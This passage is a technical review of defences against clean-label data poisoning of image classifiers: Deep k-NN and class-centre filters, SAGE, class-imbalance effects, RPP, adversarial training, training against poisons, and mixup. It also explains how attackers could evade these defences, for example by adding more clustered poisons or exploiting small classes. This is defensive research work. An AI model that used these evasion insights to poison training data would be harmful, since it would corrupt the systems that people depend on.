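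Random removal is a useful control. If a victim deletes a tenth of the images at random, the chance of losing at least one of five poisons is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The convex polytope attack failed in 33% of cases under random removal, which suggests that losing a single poison is often enough to make it fail, although some failures may come from retraining on a different set of images. The one-class SVM removed more than twice as many poisons but stopped no more attacks, so its 29.9% is not evidence that it works.

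The design of the experiments helped all the filters in two ways. First, the network had already learned its features from clean data, so the poisons couldn't distort the space in which the filters measured distances. A victim who trains from scratch on poisoned data has no such extractor and would have to get one elsewhere. Second, in the feature collision experiment, the attacker had optimised the poisons on the same network that the filter used, so the filter measured distances in the same feature space in which the attacker had positioned the poisons.

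Deep k-NN also assumes that the attacker didn't plan for a filter. The published code, *Deep KNN Defense Against Clean Label Poisoning Attacks*, tests the filter on convex polytope poisons made beforehand. Peri and colleagues describe Deep k-NN as a simple baseline that more adaptive attacks should try to beat, and they warn that it may work less well when poisons don't gather near the target's class.

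### More poisons, better placed

Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN and the class-centre filter against both polytope attacks in linear transfer learning. They made poisons for 50 frog photographs, with 800 rounds of optimisation and a perturbation bound of 25.5, and tried each set on eight victim networks. That gives 400 trials per setting, so a success rate of 0.25% is one trial. They counted all the attacks, including those that would have failed anyway. These are the results for bullseye polytope:

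| Filter | Attack success, 5 poisons | Images removed | Attack success, 10 poisons | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.50% | – | 57.75% | – |
| Deep k-NN, k = 1 | 20.50% | 36 | 49.25% | 39 |
| Deep k-NN, k = 4 | 14.75% | 26 | 46.75% | 27 |
| Deep k-NN, k = 8 | 1.25% | 26 | 31.25% | 27 |
| Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 0.00% | 26 | 26.50% | 28 |
| Deep k-NN, k = 18 | 0.00% | 26 | 3.00% | 31 |
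| Deep k-NN, k = 22 | 0.00% | 27 | 0.25% | 31 |
| Class-centre distance, 4% | 30.50% | 20 | 53.25% | 20 |
| Class-centre distance, 10% | 0.25% | 50 | 37.50% | 50 |
| Class-centre distance, 14% | 0.00% | 70 | 22.25% | 70 |
| Class-centre distance, 20% | 0.50% | 100 | 0.25% | 100 |

The Deep k-NN results fit the calculation well. Five poisons should need k = 9, and the attack's success rate falls from 1.25% at k = 8 to zero at k = 10. Ten should need k = 19, and the attack succeeds in 3% of trials at k = 18 but in only one trial at k = 22. With five poisons, the filter caught an average of 3.18 at k = 1 but only 2.42 at k = 2, because one ship among two neighbours is enough to trigger the tie rule.

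Poisons that the filter misses can be enough for the attack to succeed. With ten poisons and k = 12, the filter removed 7.4 of them on average, but the attack still succeeded 17.75% of the time. A filter's detection rate therefore does not reliably show whether it stops the attack.

Bullseye polytope evaded the filter more easily than convex polytope when k was small. With ten poisons and k = 8, convex polytope succeeded in 3.25% of trials and bullseye polytope in 31.25%. At k = 1, the filter caught 7.6 of the ten convex polytope poisons but only 4.3 of the bullseye ones, so bullseye poisons more often had another ship as their nearest neighbour.

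The perfect score that Peri and colleagues reported is consistent with these results, because they used k = 50, far above the values at which bullseye polytope evaded the defence. The results do show that the defence depends heavily on k. With k = 8 against ten bullseye polytope poisons, its success rate would be about 46% by Peri and colleagues' measure, since the attack's success rate falls from 57.75% to 31.25%.

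With ten poisons, raising k from 8 to 22 removed only four more images, roughly the number of extra poisons caught. The filter removed about 21 clean images at either setting, or 4.3% of the clean data, the same share that Peri and colleagues lost at k = 50. Aghakhani and colleagues still see the loss of clean images as a weakness, because only about a third of the removed images were poisons when there were ten poisons, and about a fifth when there were five.

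When set to remove 10% of each class, the class-centre filter removed five ship images in the five-poison test, and on average 4.96 of them were poisons. It also removed five clean images from each of the other nine classes. With ten poisons, it had to remove a fifth of the training set to stop the attack, including 90 clean images.

With 25 bullseye poisons, half of the ships were poisons and the class-centre filter stopped working. Removing 40% of the training set lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. At that setting the filter removes 20 ships, so at least five of the remaining 30 would be poisons even if it ranked every poison ahead of the clean ships. Such a ranking is unlikely, since the class centre is now midway between the clean ships and the poisons. Deep k-NN could still find all 25 poisons once k reached about 50, twice their number.

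Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker might evade both filters by adding more poisons. Placing them close to the existing ones would give each poison more ship neighbours, making it harder for frogs to outnumber them. It would also move the class centre towards the target. Aghakhani and colleagues did not test these ideas, and they assumed that the attacker didn't know about the filter. Even without such planning, the neighbour count fails if the poisons outnumber the frogs in the training set, and it becomes less effective if the target belongs to none of the training classes.

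### Characteristic vectors

Deep k-NN uses only the features that enter the last layer. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) proposed a filter for transfer learning that uses information from many layers and doesn't count neighbours. They argue that a successful poison has to resemble the target's class at several depths in the network, whichever attack made it.

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. At each of these layers, an image is represented as a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers. The filter records the mean and variance of every channel at every such layer, and these values form the image's characteristic vector. It calculates the same statistics for all the images in each class together, including poisons, to give each class a centre.

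The distance from an image x to the centre of class c is

d(x, c) = Σᵢ aᵢ [r δ(μᵢ(x), μᵢ(c)) + (1 − r) δ(vᵢ(x), vᵢ(c))]

Here μᵢ and vᵢ are the lists of means and variances at layer i, and δ is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The weights aᵢ set how much each layer matters, and r sets the balance between means and variances. The filter finds the class with the closest centre and removes the image if that class doesn't match the label. It doesn't require choosing k or removing a fixed share of the images.

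This filter should be less sensitive to the number of poisons because it compares an example's distances to the centres of different classes. Suppose poisons labelled as ships lie at the frog centre. Adding more pulls the ship centre towards the frog centre, but each poison is still closer to the frog centre as long as some clean ships remain. Neither a neighbour count nor a ranking within the ship class has this property.

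De Gaspari and colleagues tested the filter with frozen extractors of four architectures, 500 CIFAR-10 images for training the last layer, and 30 frog photographs as targets. The perturbation bounds ranged from 10 to 30. Like Peri and colleagues, they counted only attacks that succeeded when no defence was used. They also tested spectral signatures, an older filter for backdoor attacks that removes the images that stand out most along the main direction of variation in the features. The table gives averages over the four architectures. Networks trained only on clean data were 89.6% accurate.

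| Attack | Deep k-NN: attack success / accuracy | Spectral signatures: attack success / accuracy | Characteristic vectors: attack success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8% / 89.5% | 3% / 85.1% | 3% / 89.6% |
| Bullseye polytope | 66% / 87.4% | 55% / 67.0% | 4% / 89.6% |
| Gradient matching | 48% / 87.4% | 66% / 64.6% | 4% / 89.6% |

The characteristic-vector filter clearly did best, but the comparison may be unfair to Deep k-NN. De Gaspari and colleagues give the poison budget as 14% of the dataset. That would be 70 poisons in a set of 500 images, although the set has only 50 ships and their attacker supposedly can't add images. Seventy poisons would outnumber the 50 frogs, and any k large enough to include them all would fail. De Gaspari and colleagues don't state which k they used, but they report that Deep k-NN generally worked at lower budgets and failed quickly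 as the number of poisons grew, as expected of a method that counts neighbours.

The comparison also changes both the layers that supply the features and the rule for removing images, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain if the filter compared class centres using only the final features.

Geiping and colleagues looked at a network trained from scratch on the poisoned data and found that gradient matching poisons were spread out much like clean images of the base class. But De Gaspari and colleagues used a frozen extractor trained on clean data and found the poisons almost exactly on top of the target's class. When only the last layer trains, matching gradients comes close to matching features. The 4% figure is therefore evidence about linear transfer learning, but only weak evidence about gradient matching in its usual setting.

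Some feature collision poisons did not move towards the frogs in feature space and had characteristic vectors like those of clean ships. De Gaspari and colleagues found that these poisons had no effect when a network trained on them, so a filter can miss them without weakening the defence.

The filter still worked when the extractor was trained on a different dataset. De Gaspari and colleagues pre-trained a network on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet photographs, and then trained the last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With the filter in place, feature collision succeeded in 0% of cases, bullseye polytope in 4.4% and gradient matching in 2.2%, and accuracy was at most 0.4 points below that of clean training. All of these tests used frogs as the target's class and ships as the base class. The method needs a pre-trained extractor, so it doesn't yet apply to training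 from scratch.

### Filters that start from known examples

Some newer filters use information that Deep k-NN does not. For their filter, SAGE, Han and colleagues assume that an expert has already inspected a few training images and found some poisons among them. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE starts with 22 verified images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons.

SAGE doesn't use the victim's extractor. Han and colleagues trained a separate one on CIFAR-100 by repeatedly having it predict an image's label from the labels of similar images, so that distances in its feature space would be meaningful. For each unverified image x, SAGE then calculates

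score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity between x and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The number τ, which the extractor learns during its own training, sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes x if the score is at least 0.5. Since there are ten times as many clean examples as poisons, x has to be a good deal more similar to the known poisons than to a typical clean example.

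Han and colleagues tested SAGE in linear transfer learning against feature collision and bullseye polytope, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and perturbation bounds of 8, 16 and 22. Neither attack succeeded in any of the 20 trials at any bound. SAGE found 490 to 500 of the poisons on average, while Deep k-NN found fewer than half in the same tests. SAGE also removed about 270 to 510 clean images. Accuracy with SAGE was 92.6–94.3%, compared with about 94.6% without a defence.

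When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE removed at least six times as many clean images and needed about five known poisons to find most of the others.

Finding the first two poisons is the hard part for the victim, since human labellers rarely spot them. SAGE also relies on the other poisons resembling the known ones. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisons more varied by accepting a somewhat weaker attack, but they didn't test this.

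*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) starts from the misclassified target instead, so it investigates attacks that have already worked. If the network has classified a frog as a ship, the method takes the ship images closest to that frog in feature space, splits them into two clusters, and labels the cluster whose centre is nearer to the frog as poison. The paper reports that, against bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10, 99% of the images the method flagged were poisons and it found 95% of all poisons.

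These figures should be treated with caution. The text and equations mark the nearer cluster as poison, but the pseudocode marks the farther one. The method also always labels one of the two clusters as poison, even if every image is clean. Abomakhleb and colleagues report that the attack cut the network's overall accuracy to 36.7%, while Aghakhani and colleagues found that bullseye polytope barely affects accuracy, so something other than a normal targeted attack may have affected the experiment.

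Other attacks leave different patterns in feature space. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) studied an attack that lowers a classifier's overall accuracy with poisons packed tightly around the centre of another class. One of their filters flags images that are unusually close to their neighbours, and it separated poisons from clean images perfectly on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Another compares the most common label among an image's nearest neighbours with that in a group twice as large. This second filter could in principle catch a tight group of altered ship images surrounded by frog images, but Gulciftci and Gursoy tailored their filters to the accuracy-lowering attack.

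All these filters depend on the feature extractor. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text datasets and tests it with different pre-trained networks as the extractor. With one network, the filter found 100% of the poisons from one attack but none from a second. With another network, it found 1% and 99.6% respectively. These attacks differ from targeted clean-label poisoning of image classifiers, but the results are a reason to test a feature-space filter with several extractors before relying on it.

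## Class imbalance and the neighbour test

Deep k-NN compares an image's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space, so its results depend on how many images each class has. In the Deep k-NN tests described so far, every class had the same number of images, but real datasets are often imbalanced. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoor attacks on imbalanced datasets, gives the example of medical data in which healthy samples outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1.

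The filter removes a poison only if the frogs among its neighbours outnumber the ships, which include the other poisons. If the training set has few frogs, there may not be enough of them, even when the extractor separates the two classes perfectly.

### The imbalance experiment

Peri and colleagues tested this with the convex polytope attack, using five poisons, 50 images per class and the same eight architectures as before. They set k to 100, twice the size of the largest class, and cut the number of frog images while leaving 50 images in every other class. They considered the defender's worst case to be when the target's class is small. If the target's class is the largest, its images easily outnumber the poisons.

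The defence success rate fell once the frog class had fewer than about 35 images, or 0.7 times as many as each other class. Peri and colleagues then copied the frog images until there were 50 again, and the success rate became nearly perfect however few originals there were. When frogs were scarcest, copying also raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 8 percentage points, to about the level of a balanced dataset. Peri and colleagues recommend copying images in every smaller class until it is as large as the largest class before running the filter.

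An 8-point gain is large for a change to one class. Frogs make up a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images, so misclassifying every frog would lower accuracy by at most 10 points. Without the copies, the networks probably misclassified most frogs. One reason is that they had few frogs to learn from, and the filter can make that shortage worse. With ten frogs and k = 100, a clean frog has only nine frog neighbours and up to 50 ship neighbours, so the filter may remove it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) warns of a similar problem with a backdoor defence that tracks each image's loss during training. Losses may be less stable in a small class, so the defence may be more likely to flag clean images from that class.

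It isn't clear how much of the improvement in defence success came from better filtering. Copying the frog images also gives them more weight in training, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that when bullseye polytope attacks fail, it is usually because the victim has clean images of the target's class very close to the target. Extra weight on those images might protect the target even if the filter misses some poisons. Copying only slightly improved Peri and colleagues' combined score for finding poisons and keeping clean images, which fits this explanation. Peri and colleagues don't report a test of copying without the filter, which would settle the question.

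### Counting the neighbours

The result depends on k. For example, suppose there are 50 ships, five of them poisons, and only ten frogs. Suppose also that a poison's closest neighbours are the other four poisons and the frogs, followed by the clean ships and then the other classes.

| Frogs in the training set | k | Ship neighbours | Frog neighbours | What happens to the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
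| 10 | 100 | 49 | 10 | Stays |
| 10, copied to make 50 | 100 | 49 | 50 | Removed |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | Removed |
| 10 | 19 | 9 | 10 | Removed |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Stays, because of the tie |

At k = 100, the neighbours include all the other ships, and ten frogs can't outnumber them. Copying the frogs makes them outnumber the ships by one. At k = 10, the filter uses only the poison's ten nearest neighbours, where frogs already outnumber ships, so it works without copying.

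More generally, with p poisons and n frogs, and more ships than frogs, the filter removes the poisons if k is between 2p − 1 and 2n − 1. Poisons can dominate the neighbours if k is smaller, and clean ships can if it is larger. With five poisons and ten frogs, the range is 9 to 19, far below the 100 that Peri and colleagues used. Their experiment therefore shows that the filter fails when frogs are scarce and k is large, but not that it must fail whenever frogs are scarce. They varied k in a separate experiment, but only with balanced classes.

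With k = 100, the filter worked with fewer frogs than the arithmetic predicts. If a poison's neighbours always included all the other ships, the filter would fail at 49 frogs because of the tie, but it kept working down to about 35. For 35 frogs to outnumber the ships among 100 neighbours, there can be at most 34 ships, so at least 31 neighbours must come from other classes. Real neighbourhoods may be that mixed, or the filter may have removed only some of the poisons, which can be enough to stop a convex polytope attack.

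A victim can't rely on a small k, because the attacker might use many poisons against a larger class. If 25 of the 50 ships were poisons, k would have to be at least 49, which is too high for a class of ten frogs. In theory, the victim could solve this by copying those frogs to make 50. At k = 50, each poison would then have 24 ship neighbours and 26 frog neighbours, so the filter would remove it, but Peri and colleagues tested copying with only five poisons.

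Copying also works badly with a small k. Five copies of one frog image lie at the same point in feature space. With k = 5, they could be all five neighbours of a clean ship image near that point, and the filter would remove the ship image.

### When the base class is small

Peri and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which ships are scarce and frogs are plentiful, so the results below come from calculation rather than experiment.

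Suppose there are 50 frogs and ten ships, and five of the ships are poisons. Without copying, each poison has at most nine ship neighbours, and the filter removes it at any k of 9 or more. The recommended procedure would copy the ships until there were 50, turning the five poisons into 25. Each poison would then have 24 others as neighbours, four of them copies of itself and 20 copies of the other poisons. The smallest safe k would rise from 9 to 49.

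The recommended range for k, from 50 to 100 in this case, would still work, but with little room for error at either end. At k = 50, a poison would have 24 ship neighbours and 26 frog neighbours. If two of those frogs were birds instead, the vote would tie and the poison would stay. At k = 100, the frogs would outnumber the ships by only one, 50 to 49. The margin is widest at k = 74, where the neighbours are 24 ships and all 50 frogs. Any poison that survived would appear five times in the training data if the victim trained on the copies.

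When only the base class is small, copying is therefore unnecessary for the filter and makes the poisons harder to remove. But the victim doesn't know which class is the base class, so they can't exclude it from the copying.

A small base class may also limit the attacker, who has fewer images to alter. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested a clean-label backdoor attack on traffic signs, altering 10% of the images in the class that the attacker wanted the network to predict. When the attacker picked those images at random, the attack success rates were as follows:

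- 48% for a class of 1,500 images
- 44% for 900 images
- 2% for 300 images
- 16% for 150 images

Choosing images that are hard to learn raised the last two rates to 24% and 28%. These results suggest that attacks through small classes are weaker but still possible. But only one traffic sign represented each class size, so differences between the signs may explain part of the pattern. The comparison didn't include a defence.

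### More poisons than frogs, or no frogs at all

By the same arithmetic, no value of k is safe when the poisons outnumber the frogs, because 2p − 1 is then larger than 2n − 1. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the target's class had fewer images than there were poisons, most bullseye polytope poisons passed the filter and the attack still worked. They don't give success rates for this case, and they didn't try copying the smaller class's images.

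A target that belongs to none of the training classes is a more extreme case. Aghakhani and colleagues used ten photographs of flowers as targets, with "ship" as the attacker's label. CIFAR-10 has no flower class, so the network would be wrong whatever it predicted, but an attacker might still want it to predict one particular class. Aghakhani and colleagues describe this as smuggling in an unclassified object.

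At k = 50, the filter stopped every attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but attacks on the flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. To stop them all, k had to exceed 150. The filter then removed more than 70 of the 500 training images, 45 of them clean, which implies about 25 poisons per attack.

The poisons survive because the other images around a flower come from several classes. With 25 poisons and k = 50, each poison can have 24 neighbours labelled "ship", all of them other poisons, and 26 neighbours from other classes. If those 26 are nine frogs, nine birds and eight deer, "ship" is still the most common label. The filter removes the poison only when some other class supplies at least 25 neighbours, which may require a very large k. Copying images of the target's class can't help here, because the training set has no flowers.

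Small groups can be vulnerable even without a filter. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised learner that gives every member of a subgroup the subgroup's most common label. An attacker who flips more than half the labels in a subgroup can control the learner's predictions for that subgroup, so smaller subgroups take fewer poisons to attack. This attack changes labels, so it is not clean-label, and the theorem covers only learners that treat each subgroup entirely separately. The paper also cites an earlier study of linear classifiers that found no correlation between a subgroup's size and its vulnerability. Small groups may therefore take fewer poisons to attack in principle, but size may not be a good guide to which groups are vulnerable in practice.

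### Class-centre and gradient-based filters

Peri and colleagues' experiment appears to be the only published test of class imbalance with a targeted clean-label attack, and it seems to cover only linear transfer learning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (September 2026) still lists both clean-label poisoning and class imbalance as future work. The likely effect of imbalance on other filters can only be inferred from how they work.

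The class-centre filter processes each class separately, so the number of frogs does not affect whether it finds poisons among the ships. It works less well when ships are scarce because, as Peri and colleagues note, poisons can easily shift the centre of a small class. Five poisons among ten ships shift the centre as far as 25 among 50 would.

The filter also removes a fixed share of each class, rounded down. At 10%, it would remove one of the ten ships, leaving at least four poisons. At 1%, the setting that Peri and colleagues used against feature collision, it would remove nothing from any class with fewer than 100 images. Copying all the ships five times wouldn't help, since neither the centre nor the share of poisons would change.

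Yang and colleagues designed a filter called EPIC that compares gradients instead of features. At intervals during training, it chooses representative images from each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then removes any representative that has no other images assigned to it, on the theory that effective poisons have unusual gradients.

As printed, EPIC's algorithm chooses the same number of representatives from every class, so it could remove most or all of a small class. Suppose it chose 500 per class, which is 10% of the images in balanced CIFAR-10. In a class with only 500 images, every image would be a representative. None would have another image assigned to it, so EPIC would remove the whole class. In a class of 600, the 100 remaining images could be assigned to at most 100 representatives, so EPIC would remove at least 400 images.

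This follows from the algorithm as printed, but the code may work differently. Making the number of representatives proportional to class size would avoid the problem, but clean images in a small class might still have unusual gradients.

### What backdoor studies add

Lin and colleagues tested imbalance much more extensively, but with backdoor attacks. In their first experiments, they cut nine of the ten MNIST classes to the same smaller size and left the tenth at full size. They put a small trigger on images from the nine small classes and changed their labels to the large class. The table shows the share of poisons that three existing detectors caught, followed by the share of clean images they wrongly flagged.

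| Largest class ÷ smallest class | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100.0% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100.0% / 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

Activation clustering groups images by their features. ASSET looks for suspicious images within small training batches, and SCALE-UP checks whether predictions stay the same when pixel values increase. At a ratio of 200, all three flagged almost nothing. At a ratio of 100, SCALE-UP was already of little use because it flagged 84% of the clean images along with every poison.

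Removing images from nine classes also shrinks the dataset, from about 33,000 images at a ratio of 2 to about 6,500 at 100, so some of the early decline may come from having less data. The final collapse is harder to explain by a lack of data, because the dataset shrinks only to about 6,300 images between ratios of 100 and 200. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the methods' reliance on statistics for whole classes or datasets, which the largest class dominates.

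Their own detector, RPP, examines each image separately. It adds random noise to the image, usually three times, and calculates

(1/J) Σⱼ max_c |q_c(x) − q_c(x + εⱼ)|

where J is the number of noisy copies, εⱼ is the noise in copy j, and q_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. The score is the average, over the noisy copies, of the largest change in any class's probability. A trigger tends to keep the network's prediction stable, so RPP flags images with low scores. It sets the threshold using about 100 images known to be clean.

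RPP also got worse with class imbalance, but it held up better than most of the 12 detectors Lin and colleagues compared it with on CIFAR-10. Of the ten attacks tested, Sleeper Agent is the closest to those discussed here because it uses gradient matching. When the classes went from balanced to an imbalance ratio of 200, the share of Sleeper Agent poisons detected fell from 95.0% to 69.7% for RPP, from 45.6% to 0.2% for activation clustering, and from 61.3% to zero for spectral signatures.

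Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on false alarms, which implies that RPP with their usual settings should flag no more than about 6% of clean images on average. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, it flagged between 5.9% and 29.6%. The proof assumes that clean training images behave like the images used to set the threshold, which may not be true once the network has trained on only the training images.

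Lin and colleagues found that imbalance also weakens defences with mathematical guarantees. One of these, deep partition aggregation, divides the training data into parts, trains a network on each and takes the most common prediction. The share of test images with a guaranteed correct prediction fell from 56.2% with balanced CIFAR-10 classes to 14.8% at a ratio of 200. Lack of data probably explains much of this drop. At that ratio, the small classes have 25 images each, and Lin and colleagues divided the data into 50 parts, so each part had on average half an image from each small class.

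These results apply only partly to targeted clean-label poisoning. They do support the concern that a detector tuned on balanced data can fail when classes differ greatly in size. The attack's direction is also similar to the one in Peri and colleagues' experiment, since the attacker wants the network to assign images from a small class to a larger one.

But the main imbalance tests used mislabelled poisons, whereas clean-label poisons are correctly labelled. All the attacks also used triggers, and RPP relies on a trigger keeping the network's predictions stable under noise. A ship image altered to lie near a frog in feature space has no trigger, and its prediction could be unstable if it is close to the decision boundary. RPP's higher detection rates are therefore not evidence that it would find such a poison.

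## Training so that poisons have less effect

Some defences change the training so that any poisons in the data have less influence on the network. Unlike filters, which have to find the poisons in order to remove them, most of these defences keep every image. The main ones, and the tests of them described here, date from 2019 to 2022.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training began as a defence against evasion attacks, which alter test images. At each step, a program alters the training images to make the network's loss as high as possible, and the network then trains on the altered images. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

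min_θ max_δ L(X + δ; θ), with every pixel change in δ at most ε

where X is the set of training images. A network trained this way reacts less to small pixel changes. This should also hinder poisoning, because the attacker uses small pixel changes to move a ship a long way in feature space.

Peri and colleagues tested adversarial training as a baseline in their convex polytope experiment, using it to pre-train the feature extractor with a bound of 8 and 20 rounds of alteration at each step. It stopped 98.6% of the attacks that had worked on undefended networks, but accuracy on ordinary test images was 85.2%, compared with about 94% after ordinary training. Deep k-NN stopped every attack with almost no loss of accuracy, so adversarial training was a poor choice in this setting unless the victim also needed protection from evasion attacks.

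Lower sensitivity to pixel changes may not be what stopped the attacks. The convex polytope set-up allows pixel changes of up to 25.5, three times the bound used in the adversarial training. The attacker also made the poisons on substitutes trained in the ordinary way. An adversarially trained extractor arranges images differently in feature space, so the poisons may have failed to transfer. An attacker who expected this defence could train the substitutes adversarially too, but Peri and colleagues report no such test.

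### Training against poisons

Ordinary adversarial training alters each image to make that same image harder to classify, whereas poisons make the network misclassify a different image. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore had the network practise on poisons. For each batch of training images, their method does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random into practice poisons and practice targets. In the strongest setting tested, about three quarters of the images are practice poisons.
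2. It picks a false label for the practice targets. In the gradient matching version, this is the most common label among the practice poisons.
3. It runs a short poisoning attack, altering the practice poisons so that training on them would push the network towards the false label.
4. It trains the network on the whole batch, with every image keeping its original label.

Suppose the false label is "ship" and one practice target is a frog. The network trains on images altered to make it classify the frog as a ship, but the same batch includes the frog labelled "frog". Over many batches, the network should learn to classify targets correctly despite the poisons.

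The attack in step 3 can use five rounds of gradient matching instead of the usual 250 because it has the network's current weights, which a real attacker doesn't have. The victim doesn't need any images known to be clean, but must choose a perturbation bound to train against.

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, and ran 20 trials for most settings. In most tests, the attacker could alter 1% of the images by up to 16. In the table, the practice attack is the same as the real one.

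| Attack | Setting | Attack success without → with defence | Accuracy without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% → 10% | 86.1% → 81.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | End-to-end fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 91.9% → 88.5% |
| Bullseye polytope | Linear transfer learning | 100% → 10% | 92.0% → 88.6% |
| Feature collision | Linear transfer learning | 100% → 15% | – |
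| Convex polytope | Linear transfer learning | 90% → 40% | – |

These tests are stronger than Peri and colleagues' because Geiping and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defence where they could. For gradient matching from scratch, the attacker trained the substitute network with the same defence. In fine-tuning and transfer learning, the attacker had an exact copy of the defended pre-trained network. However, the tests used few trials. If an attack never succeeds in 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The convex polytope result, the weakest in the table, seems to come from only about ten trials, judging by its standard errors.

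The victim may not have to guess which attack to train against. When the network was trained only against gradient matching, two other attacks, bullseye polytope and feature collision, failed in every transfer-learning trial, and bullseye polytope succeeded in 8.3% of fine-tuning trials.

Geiping and colleagues also compared defences against bullseye polytope in linear transfer learning, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images:

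| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, bound of 8 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Training against poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.8% |
| Training against poisons, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.6% |

Two of the filters did better than training against poisons in this setting, where 500 poisons gathered around one target are easy to find. Geiping and colleagues gave spectral signatures and Deep k-NN the true number of poisons, which a real victim wouldn't know. For Deep k-NN, they seem to have set k to 1,000, twice that number, which leaves almost no margin for clean ships among a poison's neighbours.

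Most of the protection in transfer learning came from the feature extractor. When Geiping and colleagues pre-trained the extractor against poisons but trained the last layer in the ordinary way, bullseye polytope succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 10% when they used the defence for the last layer too. In the defended network's feature space, the poisons no longer gathered around the target. The network also assigned poisons near the target to the target's class, despite their labels. In the frog example, it would classify an altered ship as a frog rather than the frog as a ship.

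The main practical cost is time. Training from scratch against gradient matching took over four hours, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary training.

### Mixing images

Mixing training images together is a defence that takes much less computation. Geiping and colleagues point out that it can be seen as a special case of training against poisons. If the practice attack only overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison, the method becomes mixup, a standard way to improve accuracy by training on blended images.

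Mixup combines k images and their labels with the same weights:

x̂ = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ and ŷ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ

where the weights λᵢ add up to 1. An equal blend of an altered ship and a dog has the label "half ship, half dog". If the attacker changed a pixel of the ship by 16, the blend contains only half of that change, or 8. In an equal blend of four images, only 4 remains. When poisons make up 1% of the data, the other images in the blend are nearly always clean.

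*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) suggests another reason why blending may help. A targeted attack makes the network misclassify a small region around the target. Mixup trains the network to change its predictions gradually between training images, which makes such isolated regions harder to create.

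They also tested three related methods. Cutout blacks out a random patch of each image. CutMix fills the patch with part of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image, in this case four cutouts, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with gradient matching. The attacker could alter 1% of the images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. In the adaptive attack, the attacker prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same kind of mixing or cutting as the victim's. They report averages over 20 runs.

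| Training method | Attack success | Adaptive attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The methods that worked best reduced accuracy, contrary to the paper's title. MaxUp was the only method that brought the adaptive attack's success rate below 50%, and it lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Against the methods that lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, the attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time.

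CutMix was the only method that seemed to work better against the adaptive attack than against the basic one. Borgnia and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker can't predict where the patch will fall. But the difference between 75% and 60% is only three runs in 20, so it may be due to chance.

The follow-up, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), also tested mixing against the feature-space attacks, with 20 trials per setting. The success rate of feature collision fell from 80% to 5% with either mixup or CutMix, while that of convex polytope fell only from 95% to 70% with mixup and to 50% with CutMix. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that each feature collision poison acts independently, while convex polytope poisons surround the target as a group. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the success rate of gradient matching fell from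 90% to 50% with two-image mixup and to 30% with four-image mixup, over ten trials.

The follow-up also adds random noise to the mixed images and proves that mixing k images makes the noise's privacy guarantee at least k times stronger. In its experiments, MaxUp with enough noise completely stopped the adaptive gradient matching attack.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Poisons affect the network only through the gradients they contribute during training. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran et al., 2020) measured these gradients and found that they were often larger than those of clean images and pointed in different directions. The difference was largest when a network that had already learned the clean data was trained again with poisons added, because the clean images then had small gradients.

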